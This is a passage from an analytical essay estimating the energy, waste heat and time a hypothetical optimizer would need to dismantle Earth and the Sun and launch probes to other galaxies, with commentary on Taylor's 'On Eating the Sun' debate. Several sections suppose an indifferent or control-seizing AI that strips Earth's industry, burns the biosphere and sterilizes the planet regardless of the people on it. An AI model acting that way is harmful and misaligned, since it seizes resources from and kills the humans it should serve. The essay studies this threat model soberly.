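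In that case the land would cool quickly. Earth loses about 240 watts per square metre, enough to cool the air by 2 degrees a day if nothing replaced the heat. Inland areas would fall below freezing within a week or two. The sea would cool much more slowly, because cold water sinks and warmer water takes its place at the surface. By rough estimates, the whole ocean would reach its freezing point in about ten years. Ice would then slow the loss of heat from the water below. It might be 10 metres thick a year after it formed and 100 metres thick after a century. The deepest water would stay liquid for more than 100,000 years. A few people might survive underground or beneath the ice with their own nuclear power.

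A swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet, because sunlight would still reach Earth and the swarm would send some of its own heat inwards. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, considers swarms built from solar cells, which work better when cool. He concludes that life could continue on Earth only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit, and that people would still need some way to control the planet's temperature.

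In a complete sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, panels that radiated equally from both faces would settle at about 270 K. They would send about 300 watts per square metre to every part of Earth, day and night, more than doubling the heat that Earth has to radiate. A simple formula gives an average surface temperature of about 80 °C, and the oceans would eventually be lost.

Peters also describes a partial swarm at the same distance, which would convert 4 percent of the Sun's output to electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about two-fifths of Mercury's mass. Three degrees of warming would seriously change the climate, but people could live through it. The title of Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* is therefore right about a complete sphere but not about the partial swarm.

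### Taking Earth apart

Accounting for its dense core, dismantling Earth would take at least seven and a half days of the Sun's total output, or an average of about 42 megajoules per kilogram. Using the same power, an optimizer could remove the parts people depend on much sooner, launching the atmosphere into space in less than a second and the oceans in about four minutes.

Waste heat would slow the rest of the work, as it does on Mercury. If Earth's whole surface could be kept at 2,000 K, it would radiate 4.6 × 10²⁰ watts, about a millionth of the Sun's output. Suppose the machines produce a joule of waste heat there for each joule used to lift material. Radiating it all would take 17,000 years if the surface stayed the same size. But the planet would shrink as the work went on, and its core has a lot of mass beneath a small surface, so a better estimate is 25,000 to 40,000 years. At 1,000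 K, it would take sixteen times as long.

More efficient machines would help less on Earth than on Mercury, where the hot rock leaving the planet can carry away all the waste heat at 90 percent efficiency. Launching a kilogram from Earth takes several times as much energy, so it produces several times as much waste heat, but that kilogram can't hold any more heat than one leaving Mercury. At 90 percent efficiency, dismantling Earth would still take about 3,000 years.

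Large radiators could reduce this greatly. If each joule of lifting produced a joule of waste heat, finishing in a century would require radiators running at 1,000 K with about 2,700 times Earth's surface area. As on Mercury, moving the heat into them would be harder than finding the material. The machines would have to launch nearly 2 trillion tonnes a second, a little less than in the last four years of the Mercury schedule, and Earth's surface would start out almost seven times as large as Mercury's. Spinning the planet apart would avoid separate launches, but it would still require the energy and produce some of the heat.

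Dismantling Earth would probably take between perhaps a century, for an optimizer with enormous radiators, and tens of thousands of years, for one without them.

### Whether an optimizer would start with Earth

Earth already has factories, concentrated ores, plenty of water and carbon, and air to burn fuel in. An optimizer in a hurry might therefore use Earth first, whatever this did to the people living there, and move to other planets later.

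Soares adds that the biosphere is worth burning. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that a square metre of biosphere contains about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, which is about right for land. All the living matter on Earth would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, enough to run today's industry for about 35 years. He argues that an indifferent AI could take both this energy and the Sun's, so burning the biosphere would be worthwhile as long as it yielded more energy than it took to collect.

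The biosphere's energy would matter only at the beginning. If industry doubled every year, it would use that much energy in its first four and a half years. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the world's coal holds about 26 times as much energy, and it is easier to gather. Burning the biosphere might save an optimizer a little time early on, but that seems a weak reason to expect it to do so.

The factories are a better reason, but heat limits how long Earth stays useful. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's full output takes 44 doublings, and Earth would stay habitable for about the first ten. An optimizer that didn't care about life could continue until the heat stopped its machines. It would get about fifteen doublings before the surface reached 400 K, roughly the limit for ordinary electronics, and between 24 and 25 before the ground reached 2,000 K. At least nineteen of the 44 doublings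 would still have to happen in space.

An optimizer would therefore have to learn to build in space, and it could start long before Earth became too hot. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), SpaceX's Starship carries 4,500 tonnes of propellant for about 150 tonnes of cargo. The methane in that load contains roughly 330 megajoules for each kilogram of cargo that reaches orbit. Even if making the fuel took twice as much energy as it contained, a tenth of the power available at the ten-doubling limit would launch nearly 100 billion tonnes a year, and a self-replicating seed for the Moon or Mercury might weigh only 1,000 tonnes.

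Some computing may move off Earth before heat becomes a reason to move it. SpaceX applied in early 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Forethought thinks space could house much of the new computing capacity built in the 2030s, even without AI that transforms the economy. It also finds cooling in orbit surprisingly manageable, with radiators that shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. These satellites would still depend on chips made on Earth and on rockets becoming much cheaper. Moving whole supply chains into space is a much bigger step, and if it took a long time, factories on Earth might exceed the heat ceiling before anything could replace them.

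Earth is also a poor source of bulk material. Launching a kilogram from Earth's surface takes seven times as much energy as from Mercury's and more than twenty times as much as from the Moon's. An optimizer would probably use Earth's factories early and leave most of the planet's mass until late. It would return for that mass only if it wanted nearly all the matter in the solar system, or had some particular use for more than half the rock near the Sun.

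People would not survive until then unless the optimizer protected them. Removing the top metre of Earth's surface would leave no soil to farm. That metre is less than a four-millionth of the planet's mass, and the Sun emits enough energy in a quarter of a second to launch it into space. Ten doublings of industry on the ground could kill most people without removing that much, and a swarm made entirely from Mercury could starve them while Earth was still intact.

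## Removing matter from the Sun

An optimizer that wanted nearly all the matter in the solar system would spend most of its effort on the Sun, which has 99.86 percent of the mass. The Sun weighs as much as 333,000 Earths. It is mostly hydrogen and helium, but 1.3 to 1.5 percent of it is heavier elements. These weigh roughly as much as 4,500 Earths, including about 800 Earth masses of carbon and 400 of iron. The inner planets and the Moon together weigh only as much as two Earths.

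In 1985, the space scientist David Criswell proposed several ways of removing this matter, and he seems to have coined the name "star lifting" for the process. Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI alignment, argued in *On Eating the Sun* (2025) that a superintelligence will probably turn at least half of the Sun into computers and other machines within 10,000 years.

Gravity makes this expensive. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes at least

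GM/R = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (1.99 × 10³⁰) / (6.96 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules

or about 3,000 times as much as lifting it from Earth's. (A table in Harry (2026), *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, gives a figure ten times too low.) Heavy elements cost even more, because the builders would have to lift about 74 kilograms of gas to get one kilogram of them. Collecting an Earth's weight of heavy elements this way would take the Sun's whole output for some 7,000 years, while Earth itself takes about a week's worth to dismantle. An optimizer that was short of rock would therefore turn to the planets, including Earth, long before it turned to the Sun.

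### Criswell's methods

The Sun already loses matter through the solar wind, a thin stream of charged particles that carries off about 3 × 10¹⁶ kg a year by Harry's figures. At that rate, removing the whole Sun would take more than 60 trillion years. Criswell's methods all strengthen or steer the wind.

The simplest method is to heat small areas of the surface with lasers, microwaves or particle beams, producing something like a continuous solar flare. Gas has to reach roughly 5 to 10 million kelvin to escape the Sun's gravity through its own heat. Harry would aim sunlight at one spot with mirrors or collectors. As at Mercury, mirrors alone couldn't concentrate the light enough, and the spot would get only about a thousand degrees hotter than the 5,800 K around it. The builders would have to convert the light into beams first. Heating the thin gas above the visible surface would also work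 better, because denser gas would radiate away most of the energy before it could escape.

Magnetic fields could then gather the wind into two jets. Criswell pictured a ring of stations in close orbit around the Sun's equator, each using particle accelerators to exchange ion beams with its neighbours. Positive ions go one way and negative ions the other, so the ring carries an electric current. The current's magnetic field steers the wind towards the poles and out through magnetic nozzles. Like a rocket's nozzle, these nozzles convert the gas's heat into outward speed, which cools the gas.

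The magnetic field's pressure, B²/2μ₀, must at least equal the wind's. By a rough estimate, steering 6 × 10²¹ kg a year would take a field of about 7 millitesla at the Sun's surface and a current of nearly 10¹³ amperes in the ring. Removing half the Sun in 10,000 years would take about one tesla, three times the field in a strong sunspot, and 10¹⁵ amperes. Building up that field would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about two weeks, a tiny fraction of the energy needed to lift the matter.

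Criswell also worked out a method, called "Huff-n-Puff", for driving the wind without heating the surface. The magnetic field, rather than orbital motion, holds the stations up against gravity. When they switch off the current, they fall, and after ten minutes they would be about 45,000 km closer to the Sun and moving at 150 km/s. Then they switch the current back on, and the field stops their fall, squeezes the Sun's outer layers and drives gas out through the nozzles. The stations rebound and the cycle starts again. Several rings run the cycle at staggered times to keep the flow steady. The fall provides no net energy, because the field has to lift the stations again.

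Another method is to turn the ring so that it passes over the poles, then swing it around the Sun faster than the Sun rotates. The field drags gas along and flings it outward near the equator. But swinging the ring would take powerful rockets and a lot of propellant, and the jets would spiral, making them harder to collect than straight ones.

Spinning the whole Sun apart, as one of Taylor's readers suggested, would be much harder. By the formula for a rigid sphere, material at the equator would come loose if the Sun rotated once every 2.8 hours, compared with about once every 25 days now. Reaching that speed would take more than a million years of the Sun's energy output. It would also take about a third more angular momentum than all the planets have in their orbits. Since the planets couldn't supply enough, the builders would have to throw a lot of gas in the opposite direction.

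Another reader proposed putting a dense body, such as Jupiter's core, on an orbit that grazes the Sun, so that the body scoops up gas on each pass. The gas would hit the body at about 600 km/s. At that speed, a kilogram of gas carries enough energy to vaporize more than ten tonnes of rock, so the body would probably lose more matter than it collected.

Once the gas is in space, the builders have to catch it, cool it and separate out the useful elements. They could store the hydrogen and helium as artificial gas giants. Half of the Sun's mass would make about 500 bodies as massive as Jupiter.

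### Moving stars and making them last longer

Most later work on star lifting has had aims other than dismantling a star. In 1989 Martyn Fogg built on Criswell's idea to design a stellar engine, which would move a star through space. Others have since produced more sophisticated designs, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology.

Matthew Caplan, a physicist at Illinois State University, published one of these designs in 2019. Focused sunlight raises a wind from the Sun's surface, magnetic fields collect it, and reactors fuse its helium into a radioactive form of oxygen that leaves as a fast jet. A second jet, fired back at the Sun, pushes the Sun along and keeps the engine from falling into it. The engine collects 10¹² kg of gas a second and could move the Sun about 30 light-years in a million years. To dismantle the Sun, one of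 Taylor's readers proposed a version that would keep most of the gas and fire back only enough to hold its position. At Caplan's rate, it would need more than 60 billion years to collect the whole Sun.

In 2020, Alexander Svoronos designed a more powerful engine that would use up so much of the Sun that only a brown dwarf remained, an object too light to keep fusing ordinary hydrogen. According to *Constraints on the abundance of 0.01c stellar engines in the Milky Way* (2020), it could reach 27 percent of the speed of light in a few billion years at perfect efficiency. At 20 percent efficiency, it would take about 10 billion years to reach 10 percent of the speed of light.

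Removing matter can also make a star last longer. A lighter star has less pressure in its core, so it burns its hydrogen more slowly. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated how much mass a civilization would have to remove to keep the light reaching its planet constant as its star aged. For the Sun, this is about 2 × 10¹⁹ kg a year, or a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. They found that this would add 6 billion years to the Sun's normal lifetime of 10 billion if the gas left the solar system, and 10 billion if it stayed inside Earth's orbit. The gain is smaller when the gas leaves because Earth then drifts outward and gets less light, so the civilization must remove less gas to keep Earth at the right temperature.

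Harry got a much smaller gain from a computer simulation of the Sun. Removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year made the hydrogen in the Sun's core last only 0.4 billion years longer, although it kept Earth in the habitable zone for another 7.5 billion years. Most of the disagreement probably arises because Scoggins and Kipping treat the lifted Sun as a naturally lighter star of the same age, although they acknowledge that its core would already contain more helium. Harry's simulation includes that helium from the start, so it is probably the better guide to how long the core's hydrogen would last.

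These projects would be slow but would use little of the Sun's power. Scoggins and Kipping put the minimum for theirs at about a three-thousandth of the Sun's output. They also quote an estimate by the physicist Gregory Matloff that lifting a kilogram from the Sun takes 1.9 × 10¹³ joules, exactly a hundred times the theoretical minimum. The estimate seems to assume machinery that is only 1 percent efficient. Since nobody has tested any of these methods, the energy actually needed could be anywhere between the two figures, or higher.

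### How long sunlight alone would take

For a larger project, one of Taylor's readers quotes the usual figure that a tenth of the Sun's output could lift 5.9 × 10²¹ kg a year from the Sun. That is 8 percent of the Moon's mass but only three billionths of the Sun's, so removing the whole Sun at this rate would take about 340 million years.

Using all the sunlight would bring this down to 34 million years, in the middle of the 19 to 57 million years calculated from the Sun's binding energy. The 57 million figure allows for the Sun's dense core, but about half of that energy is already in the gas as heat. If the builders could use all of that heat, they would have to supply only about 28 million years' worth of sunlight. Using Matloff's figure for the energy needed to lift the matter, they would need about 3 billion years' worth.

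The Sun would also dim as it lost mass. A star with half the Sun's mass gives off about 4 percent as much light, and one with a tenth gives off about a thousandth as much. Given this dimming, removing half the Sun's mass using energy from its own light would take around 100 million years, and reducing it to a tenth of its current mass would take 2 or 3 billion. These rough estimates assume that the Sun would be as bright as an ordinary star of the same mass, but it might lose mass too quickly to settle to that brightness.

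Removing even a small fraction of the Sun would take a long time. In the discussion under Taylor's post, David Matolcsi, who opposes dismantling the Sun, suggested that people could take 0.1 percent of it without affecting anything on Earth. That is about one Jupiter mass, and lifting it would use the Sun's entire energy output for 31,000 years.

### Burning part of the Sun to lift the rest

Fusion would remove this limit. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules, and lifting a kilogram from the surface takes about 2 × 10¹¹, so

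(6 × 10¹⁴) / (2 × 10¹¹) = 3,000

One kilogram of lifted hydrogen could therefore provide the energy to lift about 3,000 more kilograms of gas. Even with Matloff's estimate of the energy needed per kilogram, it could lift about 30. The builders could use each load as reactor fuel to lift more, so the supply of sunlight would no longer limit them.

Overcoming the Sun's entire gravitational binding energy, without help from the heat already in the gas, would take 1.1 × 10²⁷ kg of hydrogen fuel. That is 0.055 percent of the Sun's mass, or a little more than half of Jupiter's. An optimizer might well start with Jupiter, where lifting a kilogram takes about a hundredth as much energy as it does at the Sun.

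Ordinary hydrogen is much harder to fuse than this arithmetic implies. In the centre of the Sun, a typical proton takes billions of years to fuse with another. The core produces less heat per cubic metre than a human body, so a reactor that copied it would be too weak to be useful. Deuterium, a form of hydrogen, fuses easily, but the Sun burned nearly all of its supply when it was young.

Harry describes another fusion route, based partly on Caplan's work. Three helium nuclei fuse into carbon, which then takes up two hydrogen nuclei to become nitrogen. The reactor has to reach about 100 million kelvin, and it produces 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram of fuel, a fifth of the yield from fusing hydrogen into helium. This route also needs much more helium than the Sun's outer layers provide. But by these figures, a kilogram of gas from the Sun's surface would contain enough fuel to lift about 200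 more kilograms.

With this reaction, the giant planets couldn't power the whole project. Harry finds that they contain enough suitable fuel for 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules, which would lift about an eighth of the Sun. The builders would have to fuel the rest with gas from the Sun.

### Could it happen within 10,000 years?

Taylor argues that the main reason to want the Sun is computing. She cites a limit by the physicist Seth Lloyd, under which a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy. Nearly all of a computer's energy is in its mass, by E = mc², and the Sun has almost all the mass within four light-years. She also expects technology to keep improving because people rarely lose useful inventions. She argues that a single power in control would want the Sun for long-term research, and that rival powers would want it so they could get ahead of each other.

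Lloyd's limit gives only weak support for this. A computer that reached it would have to turn its whole mass into usable energy and would run at hundreds of millions of degrees. Computers made of solid matter need elements such as carbon and silicon, so they could use most of the Sun as fuel but not as building material. Advanced technology might change this, perhaps by fusing hydrogen and helium into heavier elements, but Taylor doesn't describe how.

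The energy needed is easier to check. At 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules per kilogram, lifting half the Sun takes as much energy as the Sun emits in 16 million years, and the energy per kilogram would rise in denser layers. Doing this in 10,000 years would therefore take at least 1,600 times the Sun's luminosity. Lifting the whole Sun in the same time would take between 2,800 and 5,700 times its luminosity, so 3,000 is a fair round figure for testing Taylor's timetable.

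Only fusion could supply so much power, and its waste heat has to go somewhere. Suppose the machines produce a joule of waste heat for each joule of lifting. A radiator at 1,000 K sheds 56,700 watts per square metre, so 3,000 solar luminosities need

3,000 × (3.83 × 10²⁶) / 56,700 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ square metres

The radiators need about 72 times the area of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. Packing them closely together wouldn't help, because they would heat each other, so the system's outer surface has to be a sphere with a radius 8.5 times Earth's distance from the Sun. That is between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn.

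The table gives rough estimates for other schedules, assuming that the whole job requires as much energy as the Sun emits in 30 million years and that the radiators weigh a kilogram per square metre.

| Time to lift the Sun | Lifting power (solar luminosities) | Radius of the radiating sphere (Earth–Sun distances) | Weight of the radiators (Earth masses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million years | 1 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
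| 1 million years | 30 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 years | 300 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 years | 3,000 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 years | 30,000 | 27 | 34 |
| 20 years | 1.5 million | 190 | 1,700 |

Taylor calls 10,000 years a conservative figure and says many people who expect superintelligence would assume it takes a few years. A few years looks close to impossible. Even a 20-year schedule would need radiators that reached six times as far out as Neptune and contained more than a third of the Sun's heavy elements, and the builders would need them before lifting most of the gas.

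Removing the matter in 10,000 years would be extremely demanding, but it wouldn't break any known law of physics. The radiators would weigh more than all the inner planets combined, but about 0.1 percent of the Sun's gas contains enough heavy elements to build them. Hotter radiators would also help. At 3,000 K, the sphere of radiators would just fit inside Earth's orbit, though carbon and tungsten are among the few materials that stay solid at that temperature. The removed gas could also carry away some of the waste heat, since at a million kelvin it holds between a tenth and a fifth of the energy needed to lift it.

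Reactors would need material too. One of Taylor's readers assumed that each reactor would produce 10¹¹ watts and weigh a thousand tonnes, and estimated that enough of them to match the Sun's output would weigh a ten-thousandth as much as Mercury. The correct figure on those assumptions is about a hundredth. Enough reactors to produce 3,000 times the Sun's output would weigh almost as much as two Earths, which is about the mass of all the inner planets combined. If most of that weight is metal, an optimizer on this schedule would have a strong reason to use Earth's rock before it had extracted much metal from the Sun.

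The time to build up the industry matters much less. Going from one reactor to this fleet takes about 63 doublings, or 63 years if the fleet doubles every year. Even at the pace of Freitas's slow probe, which doubled every 52 years, it would take about 3,300 years.

On this schedule, removing matter from the Sun would sterilize Earth unless the builders protected it. With radiators at 1,000 K, Earth would be inside the sphere of radiators, surrounded by surfaces hot enough to glow. With radiators at 3,000 K, Earth would be just outside the sphere, and its surface would reach about 2,000 K. If the builders used no shield and limited the waste heat reaching Earth to 1 percent of the sunlight it receives, the removal would take about 3 billion years.

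Earth would also move outward. When the Sun loses mass slowly and the gas ends up beyond Earth's orbit, Earth's distance from the Sun grows in inverse proportion to the Sun's mass, as Scoggins and Kipping explain. If the Sun lost half its mass, Earth would end up twice as far away and get at most a quarter of the light it gets now.

### The argument over Taylor's claim

A reader named Simon thought the job would take longer than 10,000 years. He put the Sun's binding energy at about 20 million years of its output and expected inefficiency and waste heat to be serious problems in any fast attempt. Taylor replied that a superintelligence would have enough new technology to find a way, and that even a wasteful method might be worth it because more computers would help it reach other stars sooner.

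The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this was the most important claim in the post and that Taylor had barely argued for it. He wrote that the Sun is already using itself up through fusion, and that she was proposing an AI could do it at least a million times faster. Taylor answered that the aim is to turn the Sun's matter into machines, which doesn't require using up its energy, and that intelligence can plausibly make things happen a million times faster. She conceded that the arguments could be better, and added that they run into "the 'how does Kasparov beat you at chess' problem", meaning that you can expect a much stronger player to win without knowing which moves will do it.

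Ngo was right that the post leaves out the energy needed to lift matter out of the Sun's gravity before anyone can build with it, and Taylor's reply omits it too. However, her case is somewhat stronger than his comparison suggests. Lifting the matter takes so much less energy than fusing it releases that the builders would need thousands of times the Sun's present power, not a million times.

The chess comparison is less convincing. A stronger chess player wins within fixed rules. A superintelligence may find methods that nobody has thought of, but it would still have to supply the energy and shed the heat. Another reader accepted that fusion could make the lifting grow exponentially, but thought that heat and the choice of materials might still keep it from finishing in 10,000 years. The table supports him. Finishing in 10,000 years is possible only if a great deal goes right, while a schedule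 of 100,000 to a million years would leave much more room for imperfect machines.

Taylor's claim is also about what the technology's owners would want. Matolcsi thought that people would choose to keep the Sun if they remained in power. He thought an AI that seized control would be more likely than people to dismantle it, but might not want to either. Others replied that no culture has ever given up 99.9 percent of its resources for tradition, and that an artificial light could replace the Sun for people on Earth using less than a billionth of its present output. That figure is correct for the amount of sunlight Earth now receives. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether people would accept the replacement.

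### How urgent it is

One reader argued that the cautious choice is to take the Sun apart as soon as possible, because builders could later reverse that, while fuel that has burned is gone for good. The argument is sound in principle, but the amounts are tiny. Dividing the Sun's output by the energy from a kilogram of hydrogen gives

(3.83 × 10²⁶) / (6.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ kg a second

or 600 million tonnes. Over a year, this adds up to 1.9 × 10¹⁹ kg. The Sun has about 1.4 × 10³⁰ kg of hydrogen, so it burns roughly one seventy-billionth of its supply each year. Only about a tenth of the hydrogen will burn before the Sun swells into a red giant, and the yearly loss is about one seven-billionth of that smaller amount.

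The Sun would therefore use up about one part in 7 million of its hydrogen during a 10,000-year wait, and about one part in 70,000 during a million-year wait. Matolcsi used a much higher figure for the yearly loss, about one part in a billion of the Sun's mass. He assumed that everyone alive owned an equal share of the universe, and calculated that 160 people could pay for a year's delay by giving up a tenth of their wealth. Half of this payment was for the Sun's fuel, which a single person could cover at the correct rate, and half was for galaxies that would move out of reach.

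Even this overstates the loss, because a Dyson swarm would catch the energy as the Sun released it. An optimizer that had a use for the power now would waste very little by letting the Sun burn, and would lose something only if it wanted to save the fuel for later. Even if something like the control rods of a nuclear reactor could stop fusion, as one reader wondered, the gas inside the Sun holds enough heat to keep it shining for tens of millions of years.

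Hurrying could easily waste more fuel than the Sun would burn during a delay. If the machines gave off a joule of waste heat for each joule of work they did lifting matter, producing that heat would use up as much hydrogen as the Sun burns in 30 to 57 million years. An optimizer maximizing its long-run energy should be willing to spend thousands of years developing better machines, even if they reduced that waste only slightly.

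The long-term gain from dismantling the Sun is large, since about nine-tenths of its hydrogen would otherwise go unburned during its normal life. But the work only needs to be done within a few billion years. Sending probes to other stars would be a more pressing reason, but it needs far less energy than the Sun provides. One reader had defended using the Sun because delay would put galaxies out of reach, but later agreed that dismantling it was unlikely to matter for reaching them.

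Another reader suggested removing two-thirds of the Sun's mass and leaving a red dwarf, a compromise the reader admitted nobody would entirely like. Hydrogen circulates throughout such a small star, so nearly all of it can reach the core and burn, and the star could last more than a trillion years. It would give off only about 1 or 2 percent as much light as the Sun does now, and the light would be redder. Earth would have to move much closer or get extra light from mirrors in orbit.

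## Launching probes to other galaxies

An optimizer could leave for other galaxies before it finished with the planets or the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg planned their swarm to power probe launches, and they calculate that sending small probes to every galaxy within reach would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. They assume a 30-gram payload that can survive a flight of billions of years and then build an industry out of an asteroid.

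### The launcher

The launcher stays behind, so the probe needs a rocket only to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching it with a coilgun (a long row of electromagnets that switch on in turn to pull the probe forward), a laser or a particle beam. They assume half the launcher's energy goes into the probe's motion.

They give no length for the coilgun, and it would have to be enormous. At a steady acceleration a, the length is

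L = (γ − 1)c²/a

where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Electronics in artillery shells can survive about 10,000 times Earth's gravity. At that acceleration, a gun would have to be as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun to reach 50 percent of light speed, four times as long for 80 percent, and 37 times as long for 99 percent. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blog post with a more cautious design, proposes a chain of separate stations up to hundreds of times the Earth–Sun distance in length. A laser pushing on a sail needs no barrel, but its light pushes less effectively as the probe speeds up.

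### Braking at the other end

A rocket that slows down from speed v needs a starting mass m₀ for each final mass m₁ of

m₀/m₁ = [(1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)]^(c/2u)

where u is the speed of its exhaust. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at about 4 percent of light speed for nuclear fission, 8.4 percent for fusion and 57 percent for antimatter. For a fusion rocket braking from 80 percent of light speed, the bracket is 1.8/0.2 = 9 and the exponent is 5.93, so the ratio is about 457,000. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs nearly 14 tonnes of rocket, which they round up to 15.

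Because u is in the exponent, small changes to it have large effects. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* argues that the achievable exhaust speed may decide whether space colonization is affordable at all. If the fusion exhaust were half as fast, each probe would weigh about 6 million tonnes, and the six hours would become nearly 300 years. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that rocket efficiency and their assumptions about dust are the two weakest parts of their design.

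The proposed fuels would also decay on the way. The fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of 12 years. The fission rocket burns uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years. In theory, the fusion design is easy to fix by switching to deuterium and helium-3, which don't decay and release slightly more energy per kilogram. A fission probe could perhaps carry thorium, which lasts much longer, and turn it into reactor fuel on arrival.

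It would be better to brake without fuel, using a magnetic sail. Superconducting coils would generate a large magnetic field that pushes against charged particles in the gas ahead. Armstrong and Sandberg leave the sail out to keep their assumptions conservative, while *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* relies on it for most of the braking, starting hundreds or thousands of light-years before the target galaxy. The sail works poorly at low speeds, so the probe would still need a small engine for the last part of the journey.

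### How many galaxies each speed can reach

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away and slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so each launch speed has a maximum range. Armstrong and Sandberg find that a probe launched at 50 percent of light speed can reach galaxies that are now up to 4 billion light-years away. The limit is 7.6 billion light-years at 80 percent of light speed and 13.3 billion at 99 percent. They estimate the number of bright galaxies within each limit by multiplying the volume inside it by the density of such galaxies.

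The blog post *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* uses a simpler rule, that the accessible volume grows with the cube of the launch speed. This gives 72 percent of the theoretical maximum at 90 percent of light speed and 97 percent at 99 percent. But the rule ignores that the probe slows down. With the cosmological model in "Eternity in six hours", the shares are about 24 percent and 64 percent, so the last few percent of speed add much more accessible volume than the blog post implies.

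### Six hours of sunlight

The table gives results for four kinds of probe. The times are calculated assuming that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power and that the launcher is 50 percent efficient.

| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Galaxies within reach | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁸ | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁹ |
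| Probe mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Total energy before losses (joules) | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Time of full solar output | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| The same with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The fusion column is easy to check by hand. At 80 percent of light speed γ is 1.667, so one probe carries

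(γ − 1)mc² = 0.667 × 15,000 × (9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ joules

Sending two probes to each of 7.6 × 10⁸ galaxies takes 1.5 × 10⁹ probes and 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, which is less than the energy needed to pull Mercury apart. The launcher delivers one sixth of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, so launching all the probes takes about six hours.

Six hours is a measure of energy, not launch time, since launching the whole fleet that quickly would mean 70,000 launches a second. The antimatter figure assumes the builders can make antimatter as efficiently as they launch probes, an efficiency far beyond present methods. Even at 1 percent efficiency, the total would rise only to about 18 hours. The last column is the least realistic, because a probe without a rocket can stop only where the expansion of the universe has already slowed it down or where it can brake in some other way.

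### Heavier replicators

The 500-tonne replicator in the table comes from Freitas's 1980 probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit. A probe carrying this replicator would weigh 250 million tonnes at launch if it used fusion rockets. A swarm that captured 1 percent of the Sun's light could supply the energy for the small probes in 25 days, but would need more than a million years for the large ones. An optimizer with only heavy replicators would therefore have good reason to finish its swarm, and perhaps to fuse some of Jupiter's hydrogen for extra power.

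Most of that burden is braking fuel. The next table compares launches at 80 percent of light speed with and without that fuel, ignoring the weight of sails and shields.

| Replicator | Braking with a fusion rocket | Braking without fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 6 hours | less than a second |
| 1 tonne | 23 years | 24 minutes |
| 500 tonnes | 11,400 years | 8 days |

A working magnetic sail would matter more than a tiny payload. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* describes probes of about 50 tonnes, mostly shielding, with 100 to 1,000 sent to each galaxy. Launching a trillion of these at 90 percent of light speed, with the efficiencies in "Eternity in six hours", would use the Sun's full output for about three years.

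The builders could also aim at fewer targets. Armstrong and Sandberg mention sending probes only to clusters or superclusters and letting them spread from there, which could cut the energy by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The 11,400 years would then shrink to between 11 and 114 years.

### Whether 30 grams is enough

Living things suggest that a 30-gram replicator is possible. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. The replicator's instructions would add very little weight, since a gram of DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits. The full description of NASA's proposed self-replicating lunar factory would fit into less than a billionth of a gram of DNA.

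Church (2022), in *Picogram-Scale Interstellar Probes via Bioinspired Engineering*, goes much further and proposes sending engineered microbes weighing from a trillionth to a billionth of a gram to nearby stars, where they would multiply and signal back to Earth with light. But the microbes would ideally land somewhere with liquid water, and making a planet glow is a much smaller task than building another launcher. Unlike an acorn, which starts with air, water and soil, a replicator on an asteroid has to extract everything from rock while exposed to vacuum and radiation.

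Designs closer to present engineering are less encouraging. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimate that their probe could copy 70 percent of its own mass, with microchips and other complex electronics brought from Earth. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published on Centauri Dreams, adds that materials slowly deteriorate over such long flights, that the repair systems age too, and that on arrival the probe must rebuild a whole industry from unrefined rock. These objections are serious for a machine of any size, but neither they nor the example of the acorn settles whether such a probe is possible.

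A slow start would add little to the total time. Growing from 30 grams to a 1,000-tonne factory takes 25 doublings, and even at 52 years each, that adds 1,300 years to a journey of millions or billions of years. The difficulty is building a 30-gram machine that can start this growth.

### Dust and radiation on the way

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive the energy of a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing a little over a billionth of a gram carries that much. If d is the distance, A the area the probe presents to the dust and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume, the number of probes needed for an average of one to arrive is

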